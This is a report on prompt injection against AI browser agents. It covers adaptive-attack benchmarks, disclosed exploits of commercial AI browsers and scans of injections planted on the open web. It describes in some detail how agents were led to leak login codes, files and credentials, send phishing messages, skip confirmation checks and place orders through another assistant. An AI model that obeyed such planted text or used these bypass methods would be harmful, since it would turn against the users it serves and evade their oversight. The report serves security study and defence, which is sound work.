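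Detection also depends on the form in which the page is scanned. On screenshots, a version of BrowseSafe-Guard built for them scored 93.3, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.5, down from 78.4 on its best text form. Scanning more than one form can catch more attacks. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS found 73.7% of attacks in its best single form and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text forms counted.

BrowseSafe-Adapt tests whether agents resist attacks that adapt. It first runs the agent in a sandbox with the original injection. If the attack fails, one model analyses the run to find out why and others rewrite the injection, for up to 64 attempts. Chen and colleagues ran this test on 1,024 tasks. The first column of results below is for the original injection alone. The last two columns separate attacks that only had to change the agent's answer from those that had to change something in the application,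 such as a file or a message.

| Model | Original | After adaptation | Changing an answer | Changing the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
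| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

On the original injections, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 looked almost equally secure, and Sonnet 5 looked less secure than both. The order reversed when the attacker adapted. Someone choosing a model from the fixed test would not have known that Kimi K2 was three times as easy to break as Sonnet 5.

Adding the BrowseSafe-Guard detector to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite mostly delayed successful attacks rather than preventing them. The detector blocked 94.5% of pages containing the original injections. But after eight attempts, attacks had succeeded on 60.4% of tasks with the detector and 78.9% without it. After 64 attempts, the rates were 84.2% with it and 93.6% without. The agent completed 91.2% of ordinary tasks with the detector and 97.9% without it.

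### From diversion to completed attacks

WASP, a benchmark that Ivan Evtimov and colleagues published in 2025, used much simpler attacks. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker posts hand-written instructions in Reddit comments or GitLab issues. WASP measures both whether the agent starts to follow the instructions and whether it achieves the attacker's goal. In the original tests, agents often started to follow the instructions but less often achieved the goal. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports WASP success rates of 16% to 86% without specifying which measure they use, so that range shouldn't be read as a rate of completed attacks.

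An agent that tries to follow an injected instruction may fail because it lacks the skill. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they ran their small model on VPI-Bench's pop-ups. It tried to follow the planted instruction in 98.8% of runs but achieved the measured goal in 35.1%. It completed 59 of 63 attacks that required a file upload, but only one of 108 that also required it to delete or edit a file. On the researchers' own benchmark, where an attack needed only a click or two, the same model rarely failed to complete the attack once it had reached the malicious page.

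Stronger agents offer less of this accidental protection. Adapted attacks that had to change the application worked on more than 80% of tasks against Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 182 of 194 such attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard, the agent finished both the user's task and the attacker's, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

But for at least one model, there is still a gap between starting to follow an injection and completing the attacker's goal. When Chen and colleagues counted any movement towards the planted instruction, Sonnet 5 followed injections on at least 19.7% of pages, even though it had flagged those same pages as attacks in a separate test. In the sandbox, the original injections achieved their full goal on only 2.1% of tasks. The difference between these rates isn't an exact measure of the gap, because the set-ups differed and the first test used a prompt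 instructing the model not to pause for confirmation. It does suggest that Sonnet 5 often starts to follow an injection without doing what the attacker wanted. Since Sonnet 5 is a capable model, it more likely resisted than lacked the skill to finish.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) lists WASP among the static benchmarks that leading models have saturated since autumn 2025, so it can no longer be used to distinguish greater skill from better resistance in the best models. That would require running the same adaptive attacks on weak and strong agents and recording both diversion and completion, which no study here does.

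### How far the results apply to commercial products

Developers can reasonably object that attackers in these experiments have advantages that outsiders lack. BrowseSafe-Adapt receives a record of the agent's run and feedback on which parts of the goal it missed. Outsiders attacking a commercial product usually see much less and risk detection, as Anthropic has argued of its own tests. Developers also keep retraining their models, so a published attack may no longer work.

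This reply is stronger against some results than others. The Utah attacker needed feedback from the defence to beat SnapGuard, and a company might notice a burst of similar failed attacks from one account. But an attacker can also practise on a different model. Zhang and colleagues tried pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B, unchanged, on two other open models behind the same defences. Average success rates were between 84% and 95%. Much of that success reflects how well the pages worked even without a defence, and neither model is a leading commercial one, so the result is only modest evidence about Atlas or Claude for Chrome.

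The number of attempts needed isn't much of an obstacle either. When their search succeeded, Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 queries against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 against GPT-5 Mini. Anyone with a subscription could make that many attempts. Both models are old now, and newer ones may take more work.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's Arena succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker, a swarm of AI agents that work in teams, share notes and build on one another's best attempts. It broke models that had looked robust on public benchmarks, and all the targets became easier to attack as the attacker became more capable. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 resisted poorly.

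That test used 100 invented tool-use scenarios rather than a browser, and Google switched off the protections outside its Gemini models. The attacker's goals were mostly harmless, such as making a tutoring assistant record someone's vital signs. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to test whether a model obeys planted text at all, since a model may refuse a dangerous action because it looks dangerous. Harmless goals suit that question, but the results probably overstate how often an attacker could get an agent to send money. They counter that an attacker could chain harmless-looking steps into a harmful result, though this experiment scored only a single step.

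Few outsiders have run adaptive tests on current commercial models. BrowseSafe-Adapt is the most relevant to browsing, but Perplexity, which ran it, competes with the companies whose models it tested, and the results don't include Perplexity's own browser, Comet. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) covers 793 browser episodes with leading agents and checks whether others can reproduce recent red-teaming results.

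These studies are hard to reproduce because most teams don't release their attack code or attacker models, for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker that anyone can download, Siren, and it rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models. An outside tester who wants a strong attacker therefore has to build one. None of these studies has tested such an attacker against a complete commercial browser with its classifiers, confirmations and site restrictions switched on.

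## Researchers' attacks on released AI browsers

Outside researchers have attacked complete commercial browsers with their safeguards in place, but they usually publish one working attack at a time. Such a report can show that an attack worked against a particular product on a particular date, but not how often attacks succeed, because researchers rarely count their failed attempts and seldom write about browsers they couldn't break. An increase in reports wouldn't prove that browsers had become less safe either, since more people may be attacking more products.

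For some products, these reports make up much of the public evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what developers disclose about their agents, lists no safety evaluations or outside testing for Comet. Trail of Bits' published account of its Comet audit fills part of that gap.

### Comet in 2025

On 25 July 2025, Chaikin and Sahib told Perplexity that an attacker could take over a Comet user's Perplexity account by posting a comment on Reddit. The researchers controlled only the comment, which they hid behind a spoiler tag. In their demonstration, a user opened the Reddit post and clicked Comet's button to summarise the page. Without further action from the user, Comet looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from their Gmail and posted both in a reply to the comment, where the attacker could read them.

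Perplexity introduced a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete a day later. On 13 August, Brave's final test before publication suggested that the attack no longer worked. Brave published on 20 August, then tested again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it a second time.

In October, Chaikin and Sahib described two more attacks. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it, and the researchers got it to obey barely visible text in an image. They had reported this to Perplexity on 1 October and mentioned no fix when they published on 21 October. In Fellou, a smaller AI browser, visible text was enough, and the user only had to ask the agent to open the attacker's site. Brave had told Fellou's developer two months earlier. The researchers say less about the damage from these attacks than about the damage from the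 stolen login code, so the attacks are better evidence that the agents obeyed than of what an attacker could gain.

Brave's reports may also have influenced a competitor's design. Kaul Sahib, one of the two Brave researchers, says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations when it released Atlas.

### The first days of ChatGPT Atlas

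Within two days of Atlas's launch in October 2025, users had posted their own attacks on it. In one that Nolan describes, the agent clicked a button on an attacker's web page, and the page replaced the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link. A user who later pasted the link into the browser could end up on a fake login page and give away a password.

The user who posted this showed that the agent could trigger the clipboard replacement, but the theft still depended on what the victim did next. The agent only had to click a button on a page, not obey any hostile text, so OpenAI's later retraining of Atlas against injected instructions might do little about this attack. A browser could stop it by preventing pages from changing the clipboard when an agent clicks.

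OpenAI referred Fortune to Stuckey's post about the launch instead of responding to the individual demonstrations. Stuckey listed the company's testing, training, overlapping safeguards, and systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns. He didn't say whether OpenAI had fixed the clipboard problem.

### BioShocking

In June 2026, LayerX published an attack called BioShocking, after a video game whose main character is brainwashed into believing a false reality. The researchers controlled a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. They asked the agents in Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension to solve it. The last stage of the puzzle sent each agent to the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to copy login credentials. All six copied the credentials and gave them to the attacker.

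The attack ran from start to finish, though in a controlled test with credentials in a plain text file. LayerX doesn't say how many attempts each agent needed. According to LayerX, the agents came to believe they were in a fictional world where their usual rules didn't apply. They may also have followed the instructions because the user had asked them to win the game. As with the printer guide, the user wanted the agent to follow the page's instructions up to a point.

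LayerX recommends that browsers get the user's permission before an agent reads from a logged-in account, and that they let users limit what an agent can do in a session. Either measure could stop this attack even if the agent still treated the task as a game.

LayerX had sent its reports to five of the companies in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026, so the findings were months old when they appeared. LayerX says that the Atlas flaw was fixed, the Comet report was closed or ignored, Anthropic's patch failed, and the other three companies didn't respond. Mascellino contacted the companies separately, but his article includes no replies from them.

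### Zenity's attacks on five browsers

The security company Zenity presented attacks on Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft Edge at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, according to Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to click anything malicious, though they still have to give the agent a task.

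In Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, the researchers controlled a comment under a post on X and the website it led to. A user asked Atlas to do something ordinary, such as sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. Atlas followed the comment to the attacker's site, then opened WhatsApp and sent a phishing message to all the user's contacts. In another attack, it filled the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

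Zenity calls Atlas the most hardened AI browser it has tested. To reach the WhatsApp contacts, the researchers had to get past a check on the page, an injection detector, a check on sensitive sites and a requirement that the agent ask the user before sending messages. All of these depended on a model's judgement. The confirmation requirement was an instruction in the agent's prompt, so an attacker who could manipulate the model could also make it skip the confirmation.

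OpenAI had used code to stop Atlas from pressing Amazon's final purchase button, and the researchers tried for a couple of days to get past this but failed. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus bought the goods with the victim's card.

Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the risk on 17 February. In August, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the findings as unpatched. Zenity doesn't say when it last ran the attacks, so they may no longer work in the same form.

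The attack on Claude in Chrome began with an email. When the user asked for an inbox summary, the agent sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker and shared their entire Google Drive. It also let the attacker take over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts, according to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*. Zenity says the attack worked even when the extension was set to ask before acting. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how the researchers progressed from a harmless test message to full account takeover.

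Zenity reported this to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classified the reports as "informative", a label companies often use for findings they don't consider vulnerabilities that need fixing. The attack predates the models and safeguards that stopped every injection in Anthropic's July 2026 browser test, so it doesn't contradict that result, though the result doesn't prove that the attack has stopped working.

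Zenity first described its attacks on Comet in March, in research covered by SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026). The researchers controlled a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept it, the agent read private files on the user's computer and sent them to the attacker. If the user's 1Password extension was unlocked, the attacker could also take over the password vault and lock the user out. Comet still appeared to complete the task normally.

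By August, Zenity had also reached programs on the user's own computer. Such programs often trust any request from the same machine. Zenity used them to take full control of the computer via Comet and Gemini, and to corrupt a database via Edge. Google and Microsoft had tried to block their agents from reaching these programs, but Zenity says it quickly got around the restrictions. It reported the attacks to all three companies but doesn't give their replies.

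### The University of Washington study

Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington studied what happens to the same-origin policy, the rule that keeps one site from reading another's data, if an injection succeeds. They tested seven AI browsers by hand in January and February 2026 and presented the results in April.

The researchers built harmless test websites and asked each agent to read them, summarise them or type into them. They also ran a crude injection test, in which the user told the agent to follow the page's instructions. The table gives the results most relevant to an attack.

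| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Reads masked passwords | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (agent mode) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave, Edge and Firefox | No | No | No | No |

In four of the seven browsers, the agent could read both a page and an advertisement embedded in it, and type data from one into the other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that in those browsers, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

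The researchers completed such a theft only on Atlas, where a page stole data from a frame inside it and a frame stole data from the page around it. The theft by a frame is the greater worry, because many sites with private data prevent other sites from embedding them. For Claude, Gemini and Comet, the researchers found the conditions for the attack but no injection that worked. These three count among the "four vulnerable browsers" because they would probably allow a theft if an attacker got past the model.

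According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner's paper, OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. The paper lists Perplexity among the companies that hadn't replied. The University of Washington's later news article says Perplexity also declined the report, but gives no reason. Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, while Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings.

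OpenAI's objection is partly valid, because a user who tells an agent to obey a page has done part of the attacker's work, and the researchers say they weren't trying to develop sophisticated injections. But they were studying what the browser would prevent after the model had failed, which depends little on the quality of the injection. OpenAI had also already received Zenity's report of complete attacks on Atlas, in which text on one site made the agent act on another.

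Wang and colleagues tested existing AI browsers on a benchmark for leaks between sites. The browsers frequently violated the same-origin policy, both under attack and during harmless tasks.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found a risk that doesn't require an injection. Some agents combined information from different sites in their memory of past chats. If a user once visited a fake bank site, the agent might later give the fake site's phone number as the bank's. The researchers observed the mixing but didn't carry out this fraud. Zenity has since shown more serious effects with a related method, planting false entries in the browser's history. Gemini deleted running servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private code repository.

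Microsoft partly funded the Washington study with gifts, and its Edge browser was among the safer ones. This is a reason to check the result, which other researchers can do because the team published its prompts and test sites. Edge's good result may not last as its agent gains abilities. According to its own replies in the winter tests, the agent couldn't interact with pages. By August, Zenity reported that Edge's agent had corrupted a database, so either Microsoft had given it more abilities or Zenity had tested a different mode.

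The paper advises users to avoid AI browsers for now, but on their project page, the University of Washington researchers recommend caution. They warn especially about Claude for Chrome because it can run code inside web pages, which they had demonstrated by asking it to do so as the user. Zenity's email attack used the same ability.

### Flaws in the model, the browser and the extension

The Claude for Chrome attack that Constantin reported in July 2026 came from another extension in the same browser, not from a web page. Manifold Security showed that such an extension could start any of nine built-in Claude tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude's extension started these tasks in response to a click but didn't check that the user had made it. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity by default and critical if the user had turned on the mode that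 acts without asking, since the agent would then read the data silently.

This attack works only if the victim installs a malicious extension, which is harder to arrange than getting an agent to read a comment. But the model is unlikely to resist, because the request appears to come from the user. LayerX described a similar problem in May, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*. In its demonstrations, a malicious extension made Claude share a private file, send summaries of the user's emails to an attacker and delete the evidence from the sent folder.

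Koi's *ShadowPrompt* describes another flaw in the extension's code. The extension accepted prompts from any page under Anthropic's claude.ai address, including pages that another company ran for Anthropic, so an attacker who could run code on one of those pages could send Claude a prompt directly. Training a model to distrust web pages wouldn't help either, because the extension would pass on the attacker's text as a prompt. Anthropic's developers could fix both kinds of flaw with ordinary code that verifies who sent a request.

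BioShocking, by contrast, depends mainly on the model's judgement, so better training or classifiers could make it less likely to work. Most of the other attacks combine a mistake by the model with something the browser allows. Comet's agent had to follow the instructions in the calendar invitation, but it could steal files only because Perplexity had given it access to them.

Bargury (2026), in *PleaseFix*, calls these permissions "design choices, not vulnerabilities" and says the companies rely mainly on safety training to make them safe. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from working attacks that stole data and confused users' login sessions. It recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. It leaves the products unnamed because the companies declined to coordinate the disclosure.

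### What recurred after the fixes

Companies often blocked the reported route without removing the ability the attacker had used. After Zenity stole files through Comet, Perplexity added a rule in code to block the agent's access to local files. The rule depended on recognising addresses, and Zenity got past it twice by writing the file's address in a different form. Removing the agent's file access altogether would have been safer but would also have prevented legitimate uses.

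Anthropic's response to Manifold had a similar weakness. Manifold reported the flaw in May, and Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and later closed them as resolved. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the patch limited the requests that other extensions could send to Claude, but not which extensions could send them. Manifold found that its bypass still worked eight releases later. The fault was in code that Anthropic controlled, so the general difficulty of preventing prompt injection doesn't explain why it remained.

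OpenAI's repair of the BioShocking flaw is the clearest success among these cases, but LayerX says only that the flaw was "fixed", without saying what OpenAI changed or whether the researchers tried other versions of the game. Brave's experience with Comet is a reason to want both details before considering a flaw closed.

Zenity argues that no patch can fix its attacks on Atlas, because the agent's whole purpose is to read content and act on it, but defenses can still prevent some outcomes. OpenAI's block on the purchase button worked, and the attacker succeeded only because the rule covered a button instead of every way of placing an order. Under SPIDES, an agent that had read the attacker's page would need the user's approval to message Amazon's Rufus assistant, if the user had listed Amazon as a trusted site.

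## Prompt injections found on the open web

Researchers staged those attacks on released browsers to show what was possible. Several teams have searched public web pages for injections to learn whether anyone else is attempting the same thing. They found thousands, but a planted instruction harms a user only if an agent reads it, obeys it and does something harmful as a result. Nearly all the data are about the planting of instructions rather than these later steps.

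| What has to happen | What data exist |
|---|---|
| Someone plants an instruction | Counts from scans of public pages |
| An agent reads it | A collection of injections that one deployed agent encountered, but no rate |
| The agent obeys it | Tests in which researchers gave planted texts to models |
| The user loses money, data or access | No confirmed case in the surveys and company reports described below |

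### A scan of 1.2 billion addresses

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly ways of telling a model to disregard its instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers checked the matches, often in groups of near-identical cases, and removed tutorials, code samples and articles about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

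This is about eight pages per million, close to the ten per million in the earlier example of false alarms. The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. They queried those engines specifically for injections, so this total can't be used to estimate how common injections are. Half of the hosts also carry the same template, an instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely.

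The table gives the aims that the researchers inferred. Some injections have more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restricting the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
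| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 | 10 |

Most of these injections target programs that collect web data, not agents working for a user. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators added 80.6% of the injections to their own sites. Only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions, the route that Brave's researchers used against Comet. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but a site owner who makes a scraper produce nonsense may only want to deter scraping.

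Almost all the injections (99%) try to replace the model's task outright, and 43% add jailbreak-style language. The search phrases were chosen to find blunt injections, so these figures don't show that subtler ones are rare. Many of the injections would also never reach a browsing agent. In the Common Crawl sample, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page. An agent that works from screenshots or the page's text wouldn't normally receive them.

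The injections tend to stay up. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained one. This doesn't show whether injections were becoming more common, because the researchers checked earlier versions only of pages that still had one in October 2025.

### Google's 32% increase

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reports a 32% relative increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each contain 2–3 billion pages, for known injection phrases. Its Gemini model then classified the purpose of each suspicious text, and people reviewed the results.

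The increase applies only to the category Google calls malicious, which covers attempts to steal data or destroy files. Google's other categories include pranks, attempts to improve search rankings, text meant to keep AI agents away, and helpful guidance for AI summaries.

Google doesn't give the number of malicious injections in either month, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it counted pages, sites or separate injections, or whether it adjusted for snapshot size. Part of the rise could come from a larger snapshot or from one operator copying the same text across a big site. The figure is reasonable evidence that Google detected more malicious injections in February, but a poor measure of how many people were planting them.

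Google saw only a few attempts at data theft, and most of the malicious texts seemed to come from individuals running experiments or pranks. It found no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods researchers published in 2025. Google still expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because agents can now do more for an attacker who takes control of them and because automation makes attacks cheaper.

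### Cases from security companies

Companies that sell protection against these attacks have published individual cases. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases from its own monitoring, in addition to a scam page for "military glasses" that it had first reported in December 2025. The scam page made 24 separate attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it, using hidden text, encoded text and several languages. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad reviewer.

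Other pages contained instructions to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. One contained a request for the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 classed 28.6% of its detections as attempts to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% as attempts to destroy data, but it doesn't say how many detections there were. It rates severity by what the attacker wants, so it calls a comment instructing an agent to delete its database "critical" even if no agent that reads the page has a database. Google considered a similar instruction, to delete all the user's files, unlikely to succeed.

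In April, Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, described ten more pages in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. He presents each as part of a chain that ends when "a real-world action executes", but he documents no agent that took such an action. One page contains an instruction for AI summaries to credit its author. Another is the PayPal page that Unit 42 had already reported, so adding the companies' cases together would count some of them twice.

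Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint thinks the reuse of templates across sites suggests organised tooling, but it could equally mean that people are copying a well-known phrase.

The clearest evidence of criminal intent came in July. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site posing as documentation for a Python software library. The operator had filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for the library would find it, and used hidden text and metadata to tell the agent that it could fix an error by paying $3, by card or in cryptocurrency, for a licence key, which was fake. The operator's GitHub account linked to ten such sites, including the running-shoe site in Unit 42's list.

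The cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested. Zscaler suggests that the scammer may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a $3 payment wouldn't prove that an agent had been fooled.

### Whether agents read and obeyed the text

Chen and colleagues collected prompt injections from a deployed agent's browsing, and their collection is the best evidence that browsing agents encounter injections in ordinary use. Their figures measure how varied the injections were, but not what share of visits led to one.

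Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections from their collection by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, making 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden, and 1.1% when they kept the HTML. Small open models followed injections most often, at 8% on plain text. The two closed commercial models followed an injection in 5 of 800 runs.

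Some of the low rates are largely due to failed runs rather than resistance. When models received the full HTML or the raw server response, at least a fifth of the runs failed because the input was too long for some of the models. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The test also covered only summaries, so it doesn't show whether an agent with access to an email account would have acted on the injection.

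Zscaler did test actions, using an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit. It ran the agent on the fake documentation site with each of 26 models. Four made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a second test, the agent had to judge whether a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, was trustworthy. No model judged the fake trustworthy when it also had the official site to compare. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 did so in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", but the tests ran in a sandbox and no real money was at risk.

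Some site operators may have better data than any of these researchers on how often agents obey injections. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections that work as traps, for example by telling an AI visitor to contact a particular address. The operator's logs would record each time an agent obeyed, but researchers studying archived pages can't see those logs.

### What the scans leave out

These counts would not include the vendor email from the first section, because Common Crawl doesn't contain email inboxes. It also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. Many of the most serious demonstrations against released browsers began in those places, with an email, a calendar invitation or a comment on X. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns about injections in the many kinds of data Gemini reads for Workspace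 users, and adds that an attack may need no direct input from the user. Google plans a separate study of social media.

An attacker can also hide an injection on a public page from a scan by showing it only to visitors that look like AI agents. A page built for one target may have no links leading to it, so an archive may never find it.

Even on pages the archive contains, a phrase search mainly finds injections that resemble known ones. Khodayari and colleagues say their search may miss injections that are disguised, newly worded or not in English, and that it can't detect instructions inside images. They therefore treat their count as a lower limit. An injection written as a routine business request, like the restructuring email, might contain none of the 3,963 phrases.

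Broader searches bring in more harmless text. Sewani notes that security researchers explain attacks using the same phrases that are used to detect them. Some instructions to AI systems are meant to protect the user, such as the notice at the start of Unit 42's article telling AI agents not to follow the examples in it.

### Why so few losses are known

The number of losses that become public depends on several quantities:

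known losses = *V* × *r* × *o* × *h* × *k*

Here *V* is the number of pages agents visit, *r* is the share of those pages that contain an injection the agent can read, *o* is the share of those injections the agent obeys, *h* is the share of obeyed injections that harm the user, and *k* is the share of harmful cases that someone reports publicly. A small value for any of these would keep the total low.

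Rough estimates exist only for *r* and *o*. If agents visited 100 million pages chosen at random from the October 2025 archive, they would open about 800 that contain a known kind of injection. At the 1.6% rate from the summary test, they would follow about 13 of the injections, and most of those would only spoil an answer. But agents don't visit pages at random, and the fake Python site shows that an attacker can use search results to bring them to a malicious page.

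Good defences would make *o* small. The two closed models' low rate supports this explanation, as do the 22 models that didn't pay Zscaler's scammer. But most of the planted texts were crude. The models that Chen and colleagues tested also resisted nearly all the original injections, but most of those models usually failed once the attacker adapted. Current defences may be enough against the injections now on the public web but not against a determined criminal.

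There is more direct evidence that few capable attackers are using public pages. Google looked for the advanced methods and didn't find them in significant numbers, and Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 attempts to steal secrets. Neither result is much evidence about email, where an attacker can choose a victim and nobody outside the mail provider can count the attempts.

Low use would reduce *V*, and caution about what agents may do would reduce *h*. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was retiring Atlas, less than a year after its launch, and that the research firm Gartner had warned against AI browsers the previous December. Both facts are consistent with low use, but neither measures it. Some browsers ask the user for approval before a risky step. Google designed Chrome's agent to try to pause before a payment, so a user who reads the request could refuse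 to buy the $3 licence even if the scam works on the model.

Underreporting is the hardest explanation to test. A bank or mail provider sees only the user's own session, and the user may see only a finished task. Companies that run agents can more easily notice attacks, but they rarely publish incident counts.

A developer could do much to separate these explanations by publishing how many pages its agents read, how many injections its detectors flagged, how many the agents followed and how many users reported a loss. Many flags and few losses would suggest that the defences work. Few flags would suggest few attackers, unless the detectors were missing attacks, so the developer would also need people to check a sample of unflagged sessions.
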